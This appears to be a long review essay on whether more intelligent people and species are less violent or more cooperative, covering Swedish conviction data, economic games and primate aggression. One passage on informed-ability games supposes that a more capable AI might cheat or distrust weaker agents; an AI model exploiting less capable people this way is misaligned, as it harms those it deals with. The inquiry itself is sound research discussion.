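The test used a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so each point on the scale equals about 7.5 IQ points. Men without a violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with one averaged 3.8, a gap of about 10 IQ points.

Frisell and colleagues used probit regression to describe the whole range of scores. This method gives each man an underlying propensity to acquire a violent conviction, measured in standard deviations, and assumes that every step on the test shifts it by the same amount. They estimated that each step up lowered it by 0.19. Among the full brothers in the study, 6.6 per cent had a violent conviction. A man with that risk would have a risk of about 3.0 per cent if he scored two steps higher, and about 13 per cent if he scored two steps lower. Two steps equal 15 IQ points, so a difference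 of that size roughly halves or doubles the risk.

When the researchers controlled for family income, living with a single mother and town size, the coefficient barely changed, from −0.19 to −0.18. Family background might still explain the association, because these measures are crude. For example, a father's taxable income in 1970 is a poor guide to whether he read to his children or hit them.

### Comparing brothers

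Brothers who grow up together share a home, a neighbourhood and at least one parent. If bad homes explained the whole correlation, the more intelligent of two brothers would be as likely as the other to have a violent conviction. Frisell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within pairs of brothers:

| | Pairs | Ordinary coefficient | Coefficient within pairs | Within pairs, if only test error mattered |
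|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half-brothers raised apart** | 12,574 | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| **Half-brothers raised together** | 8,977 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| **Full brothers** | 119,195 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |

The coefficient was closer to zero for brothers who had more in common. With the full brothers' coefficient of −0.10, a man with a 6.6 per cent chance of a conviction would have a 4.4 per cent chance, instead of 3.0 per cent, if he scored two steps higher.

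Some of this shrinkage comes from errors in the test. A man may score badly because he slept badly the night before. Suppose that such error makes up 10 per cent of the variation in scores. Full brothers' scores correlate at 0.49, so about 49 per cent of the variation is common to both brothers and 51 per cent lies in the differences between them. All of the error falls in those differences, since one brother's bad night doesn't change the other's score. Error therefore makes up about 20 per cent of the differences between brothers (10 out of 51), and weakens the coefficient within pairs about twice as much as the ordinary one.

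The last column of the table allows for this by assuming that 10 to 20 per cent of the variation is error. That is reasonable, because when men retook an earlier version of the test after one to four years, their two scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.89. Test error could explain all of the shrinkage for half-brothers raised apart. For full brothers, it could do so only if 30 to 40 per cent of the variation were error, which is improbable. So something that brothers share must account for part of the correlation, and Frisell and colleagues suspect parenting, including neglect and abuse. They observed a correlation of −0.10, whereas test error alone would produce one of −0.14 to −0.17, so about 60 to 70 per cent of the association remains.

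The link that remains when brothers are compared may not be an effect of intelligence. Comparing brothers rules out only influences on which brothers are more alike than they are in intelligence. Impulsiveness seems to run in families about as strongly as intelligence does, so the comparison does little to rule it out. If some genes both lower test scores and increase impulsiveness, a boy who inherits them will differ in both respects from a brother who doesn't.

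Such genes probably exist. In other work, Frisell attributed about half of the variation in violent offending to genetic differences. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal History* describes a study of over a million Swedish men, in which the sons of men with criminal records tended to have lower cognitive ability. The researchers traced this to genes shared by father and son rather than to the father's behaviour.

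Comparing brothers can even increase the bias. If two brothers have very different scores, one of them may have had a head injury that lowered his score and could have shortened his temper too. Most of the remaining influences one can think of would also exaggerate the effect of intelligence, so the brothers' coefficient, once corrected for test error, looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate.

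### Offenders whom nobody catches

All of these figures count convictions, and most violence never leads to one. *Violent Crime*, a doctoral thesis (Frisell, 2012), cites surveys from 2006 and 2007 in which victims had reported only 34 per cent of assaults to the police. About 20 per cent of the violent crimes that reach the Swedish police lead to a prosecution. If assaults are typical of violent crimes, about 7 in 100 violent crimes are prosecuted.

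Many intelligent offenders could therefore escape conviction. For this to explain the whole drop from 6.6 to 3.0 per cent, offenders who scored 15 IQ points higher would have to be less than half as likely to be convicted. Frisell and colleagues think something like this explains part of their result, since less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under interrogation.

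Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether delinquents have lower IQs because the police mainly catch the less intelligent ones. They compared 13-year-olds in New Zealand who were known to the police for delinquency with others who had no police record but admitted to equally frequent and serious delinquency. If the explanation were right, the children with records should have had lower IQs. The two groups did not differ significantly, and both scored below children who were not delinquent. This is good evidence about 13-year-olds, but adults have more ways to use intelligence to avoid a conviction, such as choosing a place without witnesses or saying nothing until a lawyer arrives.

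Another check is to ask adults directly about violence. *Association between intelligence quotient and violence perpetration in the English general population* (Jacob, Haro and Koyanagi, 2018) used a national survey in which 6,872 people aged 16 and over reported whether they had been in a fight or deliberately hit anyone in the past five years. Among those with IQs of 70 to 79, 16.3 per cent said yes, compared with 2.9 per cent of those with IQs of 120 to 129. Police and courts had no influence on these answers. Intelligent people might be more inclined to hide their violence from an interviewer, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than five to one.

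Much of the gap comes from other differences between the groups. The odds of violence (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 16.3 to 83.7, or 0.195, in the lowest group and 2.9 to 97.1, or 0.030, in the highest, a ratio of about 6.5. After Jacob and colleagues adjusted for demographic and behavioural factors, childhood adversity and mental illness, the ratio fell to 2.25. This adjustment may remove too much, because low intelligence could itself contribute to some mental illness. But the drop suggests that intelligence has a much smaller effect than the raw percentages imply.

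The correlation between intelligence and crime is also about the same size whether crime is measured by official records or by people's own accounts. *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, gives −0.19 for Danish men's army test scores and their police records, and −0.22 for the IQs of 430 boys in Pittsburgh and the delinquency they admitted to. If the correlation arose mostly because less intelligent offenders are caught more often, it should have been much weaker among the boys. The two groups differ in age and country, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the New Zealand result. Differences in detection probably exaggerate the correlation in court records rather than create it.

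### How large is the difference?

The most recent large review, by Romero-Martínez and two colleagues, covers 131 studies. Dolan reports correlations between intelligence and aggression ranging from −0.09 to −0.20 in a pool of 33,118 people. With a correlation of −0.10, only about 53 per cent of the more intelligent half of the population would be less aggressive than the median person. The measures of aggression included hostility and poor control of anger as well as physical assault.

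The review also compared 1,860 violent people with 3,888 non-violent ones. *Analysis of the intelligence quotient and its contribution to reactive violence*, a summary of the review on an intelligence-testing forum, reports that the journal later corrected the average difference in IQ from −1.86 standard deviations to −0.57. The smaller figure is much more plausible because the summary gives average IQs of about 95 and 103 for the two groups, a difference of just over half a standard deviation, whereas 1.86 standard deviations would be 28 IQ points. The Swedish differences between violent and non-violent men, 0.58 to 0.72 standard deviations, were also much closer to the corrected figure.

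Even the corrected difference may be larger than the difference in the general population. It was largest when the violent people also had a mental or personality disorder, and such people are more common in clinics and prisons than elsewhere.

Intelligence seems to matter most for people already at high risk of offending. A pooled analysis of longitudinal studies, which follow the same people for years, found that among high-risk young people, the odds of not offending were 2.32 times as high for those with above-average intelligence. Among low-risk young people, they were 1.33 times as high, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. If, hypothetically, 40 per cent of a high-risk group and 10 per cent of a low-risk group would otherwise offend, these ratios would imply rates of about 22 and 8 per cent.

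This fits Romero-Martínez's description of low IQ as a facilitator. A boy whom nobody provokes or tempts rarely needs to talk his way out of a fight. However, the finding doesn't hold in every high-risk group. In *Does high verbal intelligence help prevent future juvenile delinquency?*, Jacklin describes a study of young people who were already delinquent. High verbal intelligence neither protected them from further delinquency nor made it more likely.

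### The top of the scale

Whether violence keeps falling at the highest IQ scores matters for AI. According to the forum summary, Romero-Martínez and colleagues found a meaningful link between IQ and violence only for IQs between 70 and 120, and outside that range the link weakened or even reversed.

The Swedish records do not support a limit at 120. The conviction rate fell across the whole nine-category scale, and the top two categories cover IQs above about 119. In the highest category, the rate was slightly lower than the regression had predicted. The disagreement may arise because only about 9 per cent of people have IQs above 120, so a review that pools many small studies would include few of them, and very few who were violent.

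In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) examined nearly all Finnish men born in 1987, using nine measures of offending from official records. Offending mostly fell in a straight line as intelligence rose, except at the two ends. According to the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, men with the very lowest scores often offended slightly less than those just above them, and the decline levelled off or slightly reversed at the highest scores. In the English survey, people with IQs of 110 to 119 had 1.07 times the odds of violence of those with IQs of 120 to 129. That is almost no difference, but the margin of error ran from 0.63 to 1.84, so the true difference could be substantial.

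The percentages would level off even if the underlying propensity kept falling at the Swedish rate. Each further 15 IQ points would then lower the chance of a conviction from 13 per cent to 6.6, then to 3.0, then to 1.2. The first drop is more than 6 percentage points, but the last is less than 2, which would be hard to detect in a small study. The Swedish scale also puts everyone with an IQ above about 126 into a single category, so it cannot distinguish an IQ of 130 from one of 150. We have good evidence that the decline continues somewhat beyond 120, but hardly any about what happens after 130.

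### Violence in hot and cold blood

Romero-Martínez and colleagues link low intelligence mainly to reactive violence. This is plausible, but many of the behaviours in the review, such as hostility and poor anger control, are signs of a hot temper. A correlation between intelligence and these behaviours provides little evidence about whether intelligence also restrains planned violence.

The Swedish data weakly suggest that low intelligence is also linked to proactive aggression, at least the cruder kinds. Robbery is proactive because the robber uses force or threats to get money, even if he planned it for only a minute. Men convicted of robbery averaged 3.6 on the nine-point scale, slightly below the 3.8 average for men convicted of assault. If low intelligence led only to outbursts, robbers should have scored higher than men who hit people in anger.

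More intelligent people also seem to be less violent and coercive at home. *A Meta-analysis of Cognitive Functioning in Intimate Partner Violence Perpetrators* combined three small studies and found that men who were violent towards their partners but did not misuse drugs scored 0.42 standard deviations lower than non-violent men. *Study links men's higher intelligence to fewer abusive relationship behaviors* (Dolan, 2026) reports a newer study in which more intelligent men were less likely to abuse or coerce their partners. Coercion can be a calm and deliberate way of getting something, so this further suggests that temper does not fully explain the pattern.

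The robbers' low scores have at least two possible explanations. More intelligent men may be less willing to hurt people for money, or they may be equally willing but see that robbery pays badly and carries a high risk of prison. A greedy man with an IQ of 125 can get a job that gives him access to other people's savings. If the second explanation is right, intelligence moves people from robbery to fraud without making them care more about their victims. Researchers could not detect this shift by counting violent crimes. It would also be mostly absent from the Finnish records, which cover offences between the ages of 15 and 21, when few people have had the chance to embezzle.

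For the book *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 and 756 people with more ordinary scores. The high-IQ group admitted to at least as much offending as the other group, which suggests that offending may not keep falling as IQ rises. But many of the high scorers belonged to a high-IQ society, and people who join such a society and then volunteer for a survey about crime may be unusual in other ways. Many of the offences the survey covered were also minor.

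Studies of psychopathy offer another way to separate temper from callousness. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies of psychopathy and related disorders, with 46,784 participants. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy as a whole was −0.07, so psychopaths are, if anything, slightly less intelligent than other people. Fiction, by contrast, often portrays them as brilliant, and the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley included good intelligence in his influential 1941 description of psychopaths.

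The correlation with intelligence differs between the traits that make up psychopathy. It was −0.16 for the emotional traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, so more intelligent people tend to be slightly less callous. This mildly supports the view that intelligence improves people's aims. But the correlation accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in these traits. That is much too little to support Sumner's idea that psychopaths can't empathise because something is missing from their cognition, at least if IQ tests would detect what is missing.

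The interpersonal traits, which include superficial charm, lying and manipulation, had a positive correlation of 0.14 with full IQ scores. We would expect this if some intelligent people harmed others by deceiving them instead of hitting them. But the result is fragile, because it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found no significant correlation when they analysed the verbal and non-verbal parts of the IQ score separately.

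Together, these studies support the claim that more intelligent people commit fewer assaults and robberies. Crime records are poor evidence of whether they also do less harm of the kinds that require patience, trust or a position of power. Experiments in which people can gain by cheating and nobody will punish them are a better test of that.

### Could aggression hold back intelligence?

Violence could also lower intelligence. A boy who fights at school may miss lessons as punishment and learn less, and fights can cause head injuries that impair thinking.

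In 1987, the psychologists Rowell Huesmann, Leonard Eron and Patty Yarmel reported on a study that followed about 600 people from age 8 to age 30. Those who had been aggressive at 8 did worse intellectually at 30 than their childhood IQs would have predicted. Childhood IQ did not predict how aggression changed after age 8. The psychologists proposed that low intelligence makes it easier for a small child to pick up aggressive habits, which then interfere with learning.

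If they are right, scores on a test at 18 partly reflect damage from years of aggression, so the Swedish coefficients overstate the effect of intelligence on violence. Some of the Swedish convictions also came before the test, since courts there can convict people from the age of 15.

Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber (1993), in *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency*, looked for the same effect in the Pittsburgh boys, who were about 13. Boys who had committed serious offences, such as stealing cars or selling drugs, scored 8 to 10 IQ points lower than the others. Delinquent boys might score lower because they don't try, so the researchers adjusted for how motivated each boy seemed during the test. The relationship remained after they adjusted for this, race and class, and they found no support for the idea that delinquency lowers IQ scores.

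The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because aggression has had less time to interfere with a boy's education by 13 than by 30. Low IQ and bad behaviour also go together before children start school, as Frisell and colleagues note, so missed lessons can't have created the whole correlation. But this doesn't show whether low IQ or bad behaviour came first, or whether something earlier, such as a difficult birth, caused both.

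### What would settle it

Comparisons between countries provide no usable evidence on whether more intelligent people are less violent. Estimates of national IQ often rest on small, unrepresentative samples and on tests that may not measure the same thing in different populations. Countries also differ in wealth, policing and much else.

A better approach is to find something that changed people's intelligence for reasons unrelated to their families or temperaments, and see whether their violence changed too. School reforms come close. Norway lengthened compulsory schooling in different places at different times, so boys of similar backgrounds got different amounts of it. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway estimated in 2012 that each extra year raised young men's IQ scores by 3.7 points. Sweden carried out a similar reform, and Randi Hjalmarsson, Helena Holmlund and Matthew Lindquist estimated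 in 2015 that each extra year of school made men about 7 per cent less likely to have a criminal conviction.

We can compare this figure with the one we would expect from the data on Swedish brothers. A gain of 3.7 IQ points is about half a step on the conscripts' scale. If the full brothers' coefficient of −0.10 is entirely an effect of intelligence, half a step would reduce the chance of a violent conviction from 6.6 per cent to about 6.0 per cent, a relative fall of roughly 9 per cent. The two figures are encouragingly close, although the first is for all crime and the second is for violent crime.

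But school also keeps teenagers under supervision and improves their prospects of a job they would not want to lose, and either of these could reduce crime among boys who had become no more intelligent. Studies of lead exposure have a similar problem. Children who take in more lead, for instance from old paint or pipes, tend to have lower IQs, and researchers can compare children whose exposure differed for reasons that have little to do with their parents. But lead also seems to damage self-control directly, so if exposed children were more violent, researchers could not tell which kind of damage was responsible.

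No single study of this kind can show whether intelligence itself reduces violence, but several together could, because each intervention has different side effects. For example, treating iodine deficiency in pregnancy can raise children's intelligence without keeping them in school longer. If schooling, cleaner pipes and iodine all reduced violence by about the same amount per IQ point gained, intelligence itself would be the most likely cause. If violence fell only where people also gained self-control or better jobs, those would be the causes, and higher intelligence alone would probably not make anyone more peaceful.

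## Do more intelligent people cooperate more when cheating pays?

In laboratory games, more intelligent people cooperate more when cheating would leave them worse off later, but the results are mixed when it wouldn't. Crime records can't show whether intelligent people are less willing to hurt others or just quicker to see that robbery pays badly. Games come closer because the researchers decide how much a player gains by cheating and whether the victim can retaliate.

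### Sorting players by test score

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, the economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) split university students into two groups by intelligence and had each group play the prisoner's dilemma. The students first took a Raven test, in which people choose the piece that completes a grid of patterns. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another. The researchers didn't explain the split, and of about 100 students they questioned afterwards, only one or two guessed the reason.

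In each round, both players earned 48 units if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Everyone then moved on to a new partner, and this continued for 45 minutes in most sessions.

Cheating a partner who retaliates for the rest of the match therefore gains 2 units immediately but loses 69 later on average (23 in each of three further rounds).

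Over roughly the first 20 rounds, cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring groups. *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2014), by the same researchers, reports that in the first eight sessions cooperation in the lower-scoring groups declined slightly.

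In Proto and colleagues' experiment, an estimated 4 per cent of the higher-scoring players were defecting in every round by the end, compared with 44 per cent of the lower-scoring ones. Constant defection was a mistake even in the lower-scoring groups, where it earned players about 29 units a round. They could have earned about 36 by cooperating with partners who cooperated.

### How small lapses add up

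The groups differed mainly in how players treated a partner who had just cooperated. After a round in which both had cooperated, lower-scoring players were more likely to defect, although none of the usual strategies involves defecting then. Across all players, only about 2.5 per cent of choices after mutual cooperation were defections. After a partner's defection, both groups usually defected in return, and the higher scorers did so at least as reliably.

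Even rare lapses can do a lot of damage. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of breaking off mutual cooperation in any round, cooperation has about a 94 per cent chance of lasting three more rounds, because both players must keep cooperating in all three (0.99⁶). If each player's chance of a lapse is 5 per cent, that falls to about 74 per cent. People who have just been cheated may also defect at the start of their next match, which harms a partner who did nothing wrong.

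Proto and colleagues compare the lapses to "goal neglect", in which people fail to follow a rule they know and could repeat if asked. In one test, people read out the letters on the right of a screen until a minus sign signals a switch to the left. People with lower intelligence more often keep reading from the right.

If the comparison is right, intelligence should matter only when players have a temptation to resist. The researchers tested this with the stag hunt game. Two players who both hunt the stag get 48 units each, a player who hunts hares gets 25 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A player whose partner is hunting the stag would immediately lose 23 units by switching to hares, so switching offers no short-run gain to weigh against a long-run loss. Both groups soon learned to hunt the stag together and kept doing so.

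The researchers also tested the battle of the sexes, a game in which the players prefer different outcomes but get nothing unless they choose the same one. The player whose preference wins gets 48 and the other gets 25, so the fair solution is to take turns. Higher-scoring players started taking turns somewhat sooner, but once a pair had started, both groups kept to it about equally well. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that players got 48 each if both compromised, but one could get 52 by taking the better outcome while the other compromised. With this small temptation, higher-scoring groups compromised more often than lower-scoring ones.

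### Shorter matches

The higher-scoring groups also largely lost their advantage when the chance of another round fell from 75 to 50 per cent. Cooperation rose in only one of their four sessions and fell or stayed roughly level in the other three. In the lower-scoring sessions, it fell to very low rates.

Cheating a partner who would retaliate was still unprofitable, since the cheater gained 2 units and could expect to lose 23 later. But cooperating first had become riskier. A player who cooperates first and meets a constant defector gets 12 units instead of 25. In the longer matches, a player who cooperated until cheated could expect 67 more units than a constant defector if the partner also cooperated until cheated, and 13 fewer if the partner always defected. Cooperating was therefore worth the risk if at least 16 per cent of partners would do the same. In the shorter matches the possible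 gain was only 21 units, so at least 38 per cent of partners had to be cooperative.

This shows that the more intelligent students did not cooperate unconditionally, and that a group of intelligent people can get stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them. By the end of the short-match sessions, the higher-scoring players could expect about 30 units a round, while mutual cooperation would have given them 48.

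### When nothing can be gained later

Players in a short match might still face another round. Kanazawa and Fontaine removed that possibility in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma Game* (2013) by having 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, play a single anonymous round with the same payoffs as Ann and Ben. The participants then took an intelligence test. Of those who scored above the median, 37 per cent had cooperated, compared with 53 per cent of the rest.

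Kanazawa and Fontaine offer an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors rarely if ever dealt anonymously with someone they would never meet again, so people tend to behave as if their choices could affect their reputation. More intelligent people find it easier to understand that their choices in this game can't affect their reputation.

The evidence for this is thin. The two percentages represent 11 people out of 30 and 20 out of 38, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. An analysis that used everyone's exact score was only just statistically significant, and within the higher-scoring half there was no sign that higher scores went with more defection. The 53 per cent figure is also close to what random choices would produce, so some of the lower scorers may have been confused rather than generous.

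In 2009 the economist Stephen Burks and three colleagues published a different result, from about a thousand trainee truck drivers. In their version of the game, one player moved first and the other responded. More intelligent first movers were more cooperative, although Kanazawa and Fontaine note that this was no longer significant after allowing for attitudes to risk. The second movers are more revealing because they had nothing further to gain, so someone who cared only about money would have given nothing back. They chose a response to each possible first move, and according to Proto and colleagues, the more intelligent ones gave back more to a generous partner and less to a mean one.

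Experiments on giving are just as divided. In the simplest, the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) lists nine studies that used this game or similar ones. More intelligent people gave less in four, including Kanazawa and Fontaine's, and gave more in three. The other two found no relationship.

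Outside the laboratory, Elinder and Erixson linked the army test scores of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all men, to tax records of charitable gifts. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* that men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40 per cent more likely to have given to charity. Petrova also reports that comparisons within 5,786 pairs of male twins suggested that shared background explained about half of the links between intelligence and helpful behaviour. Differences in income did not explain these links.

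The tax records cover only gifts of at least 200 kronor (about $20) to approved charities, so they miss smaller gifts and time spent helping a neighbour. The twins also seem to include non-identical pairs, who can inherit different temperaments. Still, donors get little in return for helping strangers, apart from a modest tax reduction for some donors. I think this is the best evidence that more intelligent people are somewhat more generous, and not just better at judging what will benefit them.

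### College averages and meta-analyses

In an earlier study, the economist Garett Jones compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at different American universities. Proto and colleagues report that Jones found in 2008 that cooperation was 5 to 8 per cent higher for every 100 points on a university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test.

Jones did not have the players' own scores and used their university's average instead. Students at selective universities also tend to come from richer families and may be more likely to know each other or to have studied economics. Even if intelligence does explain the higher cooperation, we can't tell from the averages whether intelligent individuals cooperate more with everyone or only with each other.

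A later experiment by Omar Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Jaap Weel suggests that it is partly the second. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* reports that cognitive ability did not predict how often an individual cooperated over ten rounds, but pairs with higher average ability cooperated more. This would make sense if able players respond more consistently to what their partners do. Two such players would keep cooperating, while one paired with an unreliable partner would soon start to retaliate.

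A meta-analysis of individual test scores would be better evidence than college averages, but the large meta-analyses of these games address other questions. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and behaviour in six games, and found average correlations between the two ranging from −0.18 to 0.26. Even traits closely connected to kindness or greed predict behaviour in these games only modestly, so it would be surprising if intelligence had a large effect in every kind of game.

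*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* combines 67 studies that pushed people towards either intuition or careful thought. Careful thought reduced cooperation only when cooperating could not benefit the player. That would fit Kanazawa and Fontaine's result. However, other researchers later found no clear effect after they left out experiments that prompted people to rely on their emotions. Thinking for longer is also different from being more intelligent, since a very able player may reach the same conclusion in a second.

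### When players know who is more intelligent

In most of these experiments, players knew nothing about their partners' ability. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) told some players roughly how their partners had scored on a Raven test. A line on the screen showed the player's own score and a narrow range containing the partner's. The payoffs and the 75 per cent chance of another round were the same as in the original experiment.

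By the tenth match, the information had made players about 15 percentage points less likely to open with cooperation. The change came from the higher scorer in each pair, while the lower scorers did not significantly change their behaviour. As a result, the lower scorers' odds of being cheated in the opening round rose by about 80 per cent. The higher scorers earned no significant benefit, and later in the session they largely went back to cooperating.

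Lambrecht and colleagues suggest two possible motives. The higher scorers may have expected a less able partner to defect, and defected to protect themselves. Or they may have expected the partner to cooperate whatever happened, and tried to take advantage. In the published paper, they favour the first explanation and say that more intelligent players trust less able partners less. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos found support for this in a related experiment, *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*. They compared sorted groups with mixed ones, and found that players became less forgiving when their partners were more likely to make mistakes.

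In the battle of the sexes, the effect of knowing the scores depended on how unequal the payoffs were. When the two players stood to get 48 and 25, players who knew they had the higher score insisted on their preferred outcome more often. Pairs then failed to agree more often, and the lower scorers earned less. When the payoffs were 48 and 12, the higher scorers gave way more often, and the lower scorers earned more than they did without the information. Lambrecht and colleagues conjecture that, where agreement was hard to reach, the scores helped players settle who should give way, perhaps because the higher payoff seemed fair compensation for the lower score.

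A more capable agent may therefore treat a less capable one worse than it treats its equals, even if it has no wish to harm anyone. It may refuse to risk cooperating because it expects the weaker agent to make mistakes, or it may cheat because it expects an easy victim. In this experiment, the higher scorers could discover that cheating was a poor policy because retaliation by weaker players hurt them exactly as much as retaliation by anyone else. They would not have learned this from partners who could not retaliate. The players were all students, so the differences in their ability were small compared with those that might one day exist between people and AI.

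Mixing people of different ability is not harmful in itself. In the original experiment, some sessions combined higher and lower scorers without revealing anyone's score. Cooperation in these sessions rose over time among both groups, and was at least 14 percentage points higher overall than in sessions with only lower scorers. The higher scorers did not do significantly worse than in sessions with only higher scorers.

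### Kindness or foresight?

The higher-scoring students did not cooperate more than the lower-scoring ones in the first round or when matches were short. If intelligence made people kinder, they should have done so in both cases. When Proto and colleagues asked players afterwards about their motives, the two groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice.

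The researchers also sorted some players by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, and found almost the opposite pattern. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of the difference faded as everyone gained experience. Agreeableness seems to affect how people treat a stranger before they know what to expect, while intelligence affects what they learn from how the stranger treats them.

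Foresight and consistency therefore explain the repeated games better than kindness does. But they don't explain why more intelligent Swedes give more to charity, or why the more intelligent truck drivers repaid generous partners. Intelligence probably has a fairly strong link with cooperation that benefits the cooperator, and a weaker, less certain link with generosity. The link with generosity doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence makes people generous, since upbringing or temperament, for example, could produce both.

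For a better test, researchers could sort players by score, let pairs cooperate for many rounds, and then announce that the next round was the last. One player would move first. If that player cooperated, the second would see this and decide in private whether to cooperate too. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, cooperating would cost the second player $2 and give the first player $3 more. Because no rounds would follow, foresight would give the second player no reason to cooperate. The researchers would need to check that everyone understood this, since a confused player might cooperate out of habit.

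If the higher scorers still returned cooperation more often than the lower scorers in the last round, they would show more concern for their partners, or at least for fairness. If they cooperated more until the last round and then cheated more, their restraint would have depended on the threat of retaliation. The truck drivers' game is the closest existing test, and its more intelligent second movers looked more fair-minded than calculating. But only a few dollars were at stake, and someone who returns a small favour to a stranger might still cheat for a much larger sum.

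## Are more intelligent species less aggressive?

More intelligent species are not reliably less aggressive. Chimpanzees and bonobos are about equally intelligent, yet chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups, while bonobos rarely kill each other. Among primates, females of larger-brained species quarrel more.

### Why species are hard to compare

Chimpanzees and mice differ in diet, lifespan, mating habits and group size as well as intelligence, and any of these could affect how often they fight. Hand-picked examples, such as the elephants and orangutans LeCun and Zador cite, therefore can't establish a trend.

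Species also resemble each other because of shared ancestry. Suppose ten monkey species all have large brains and fight a lot. If they inherited both traits from one ancestor, the ten species provide little more evidence than one. Biologists allow for this by using the family tree to estimate how similar the species would be from ancestry alone.

Another problem is that few species have taken the same intelligence tests, so most comparisons use the size of the brain or of the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, which is important for perception and complex thought. Both are rough guides to intelligence. According to *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, macaques and baboons did about as well as great apes on a large set of tests, although apes have much bigger brains.

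### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are unusually good to compare because they separated only one or two million years ago. In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave both species the same tests. Their abilities were similar overall, though chimpanzees were better with tools and bonobos at some social tasks.

Researchers have recorded far more killings by chimpanzees than by bonobos. In 2014 the primatologist Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled five decades of observations from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees and one suspected killing by bonobos. Researchers had witnessed 58 of the chimpanzee killings. About two-thirds of the chimpanzee killings were attacks on another community, and the attackers typically outnumbered their victim eight to one.

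These odds suggest proactive aggression. In the *Richard Wrangham* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Wrangham described chimpanzees that ran back to their own territory when they heard a larger party, but stalked and attacked neighbours they found alone. Such attacks can benefit the attackers. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, published in 2025, describes chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda that killed many of their neighbours and took over some of their land. The females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it.

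The anthropologist Brian Ferguson disputes that chimpanzees evolved to kill. In Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*, he links the killings to competition for resources and human disturbance. But Wilson and colleagues found that killing rates were unrelated to their measures of human impact. Ferguson accepts, in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are “Adaptive”*, that chimpanzees may kill when competition is intense. He rejects the stronger claim that they have an inborn tendency to kill outsiders whenever it is safe.

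Rates of killing also vary a lot between chimpanzee populations. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that killings are more common in eastern populations than in western ones, and typically increase with population density and the number of adult males. Eastern chimpanzees are presumably no less intelligent than western ones, so intelligence doesn't explain the difference.

However, bonobos are not gentle in everyday life. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 male bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 14 male chimpanzees in Tanzania. The researchers recorded 654 aggressive acts in about 7,300 hours of watching chimpanzees, or one every 11 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Male Bonobos, Close Human Relatives Long Thought to Be Peaceful*. The rate for bonobos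 was 2.8 times as high, or about one every four hours, and the difference was slightly larger for physical attacks alone.

Bonobos may fight more often but less severely. The killings support this, but *Bonobos are more aggressive than previously thought* (2024) notes that the researchers could not assess how often the attacks caused wounds.

Maud Mouginot, who led the research, told The New York Times (2024) that male bonobos probably attack each other more than male chimpanzees do because it is less risky for them. Male chimpanzees form more coalitions, so one who starts a fight may have to face his rival's allies too. If so, coalitions deter everyday fighting among male chimpanzees but also make it easier for them to kill.

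A newer study, *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026), compared the two species in zoos, where their food and surroundings are more alike. The researchers recorded 3,243 aggressive acts in 13 bonobo groups and nine chimpanzee groups. They found no overall difference between the species, even in physical attacks alone. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, whereas male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Groups varied so much that bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive. But zoo groups never meet hostile neighbours, so the study could not measure violence between groups, which is where the species differ most in the wild.

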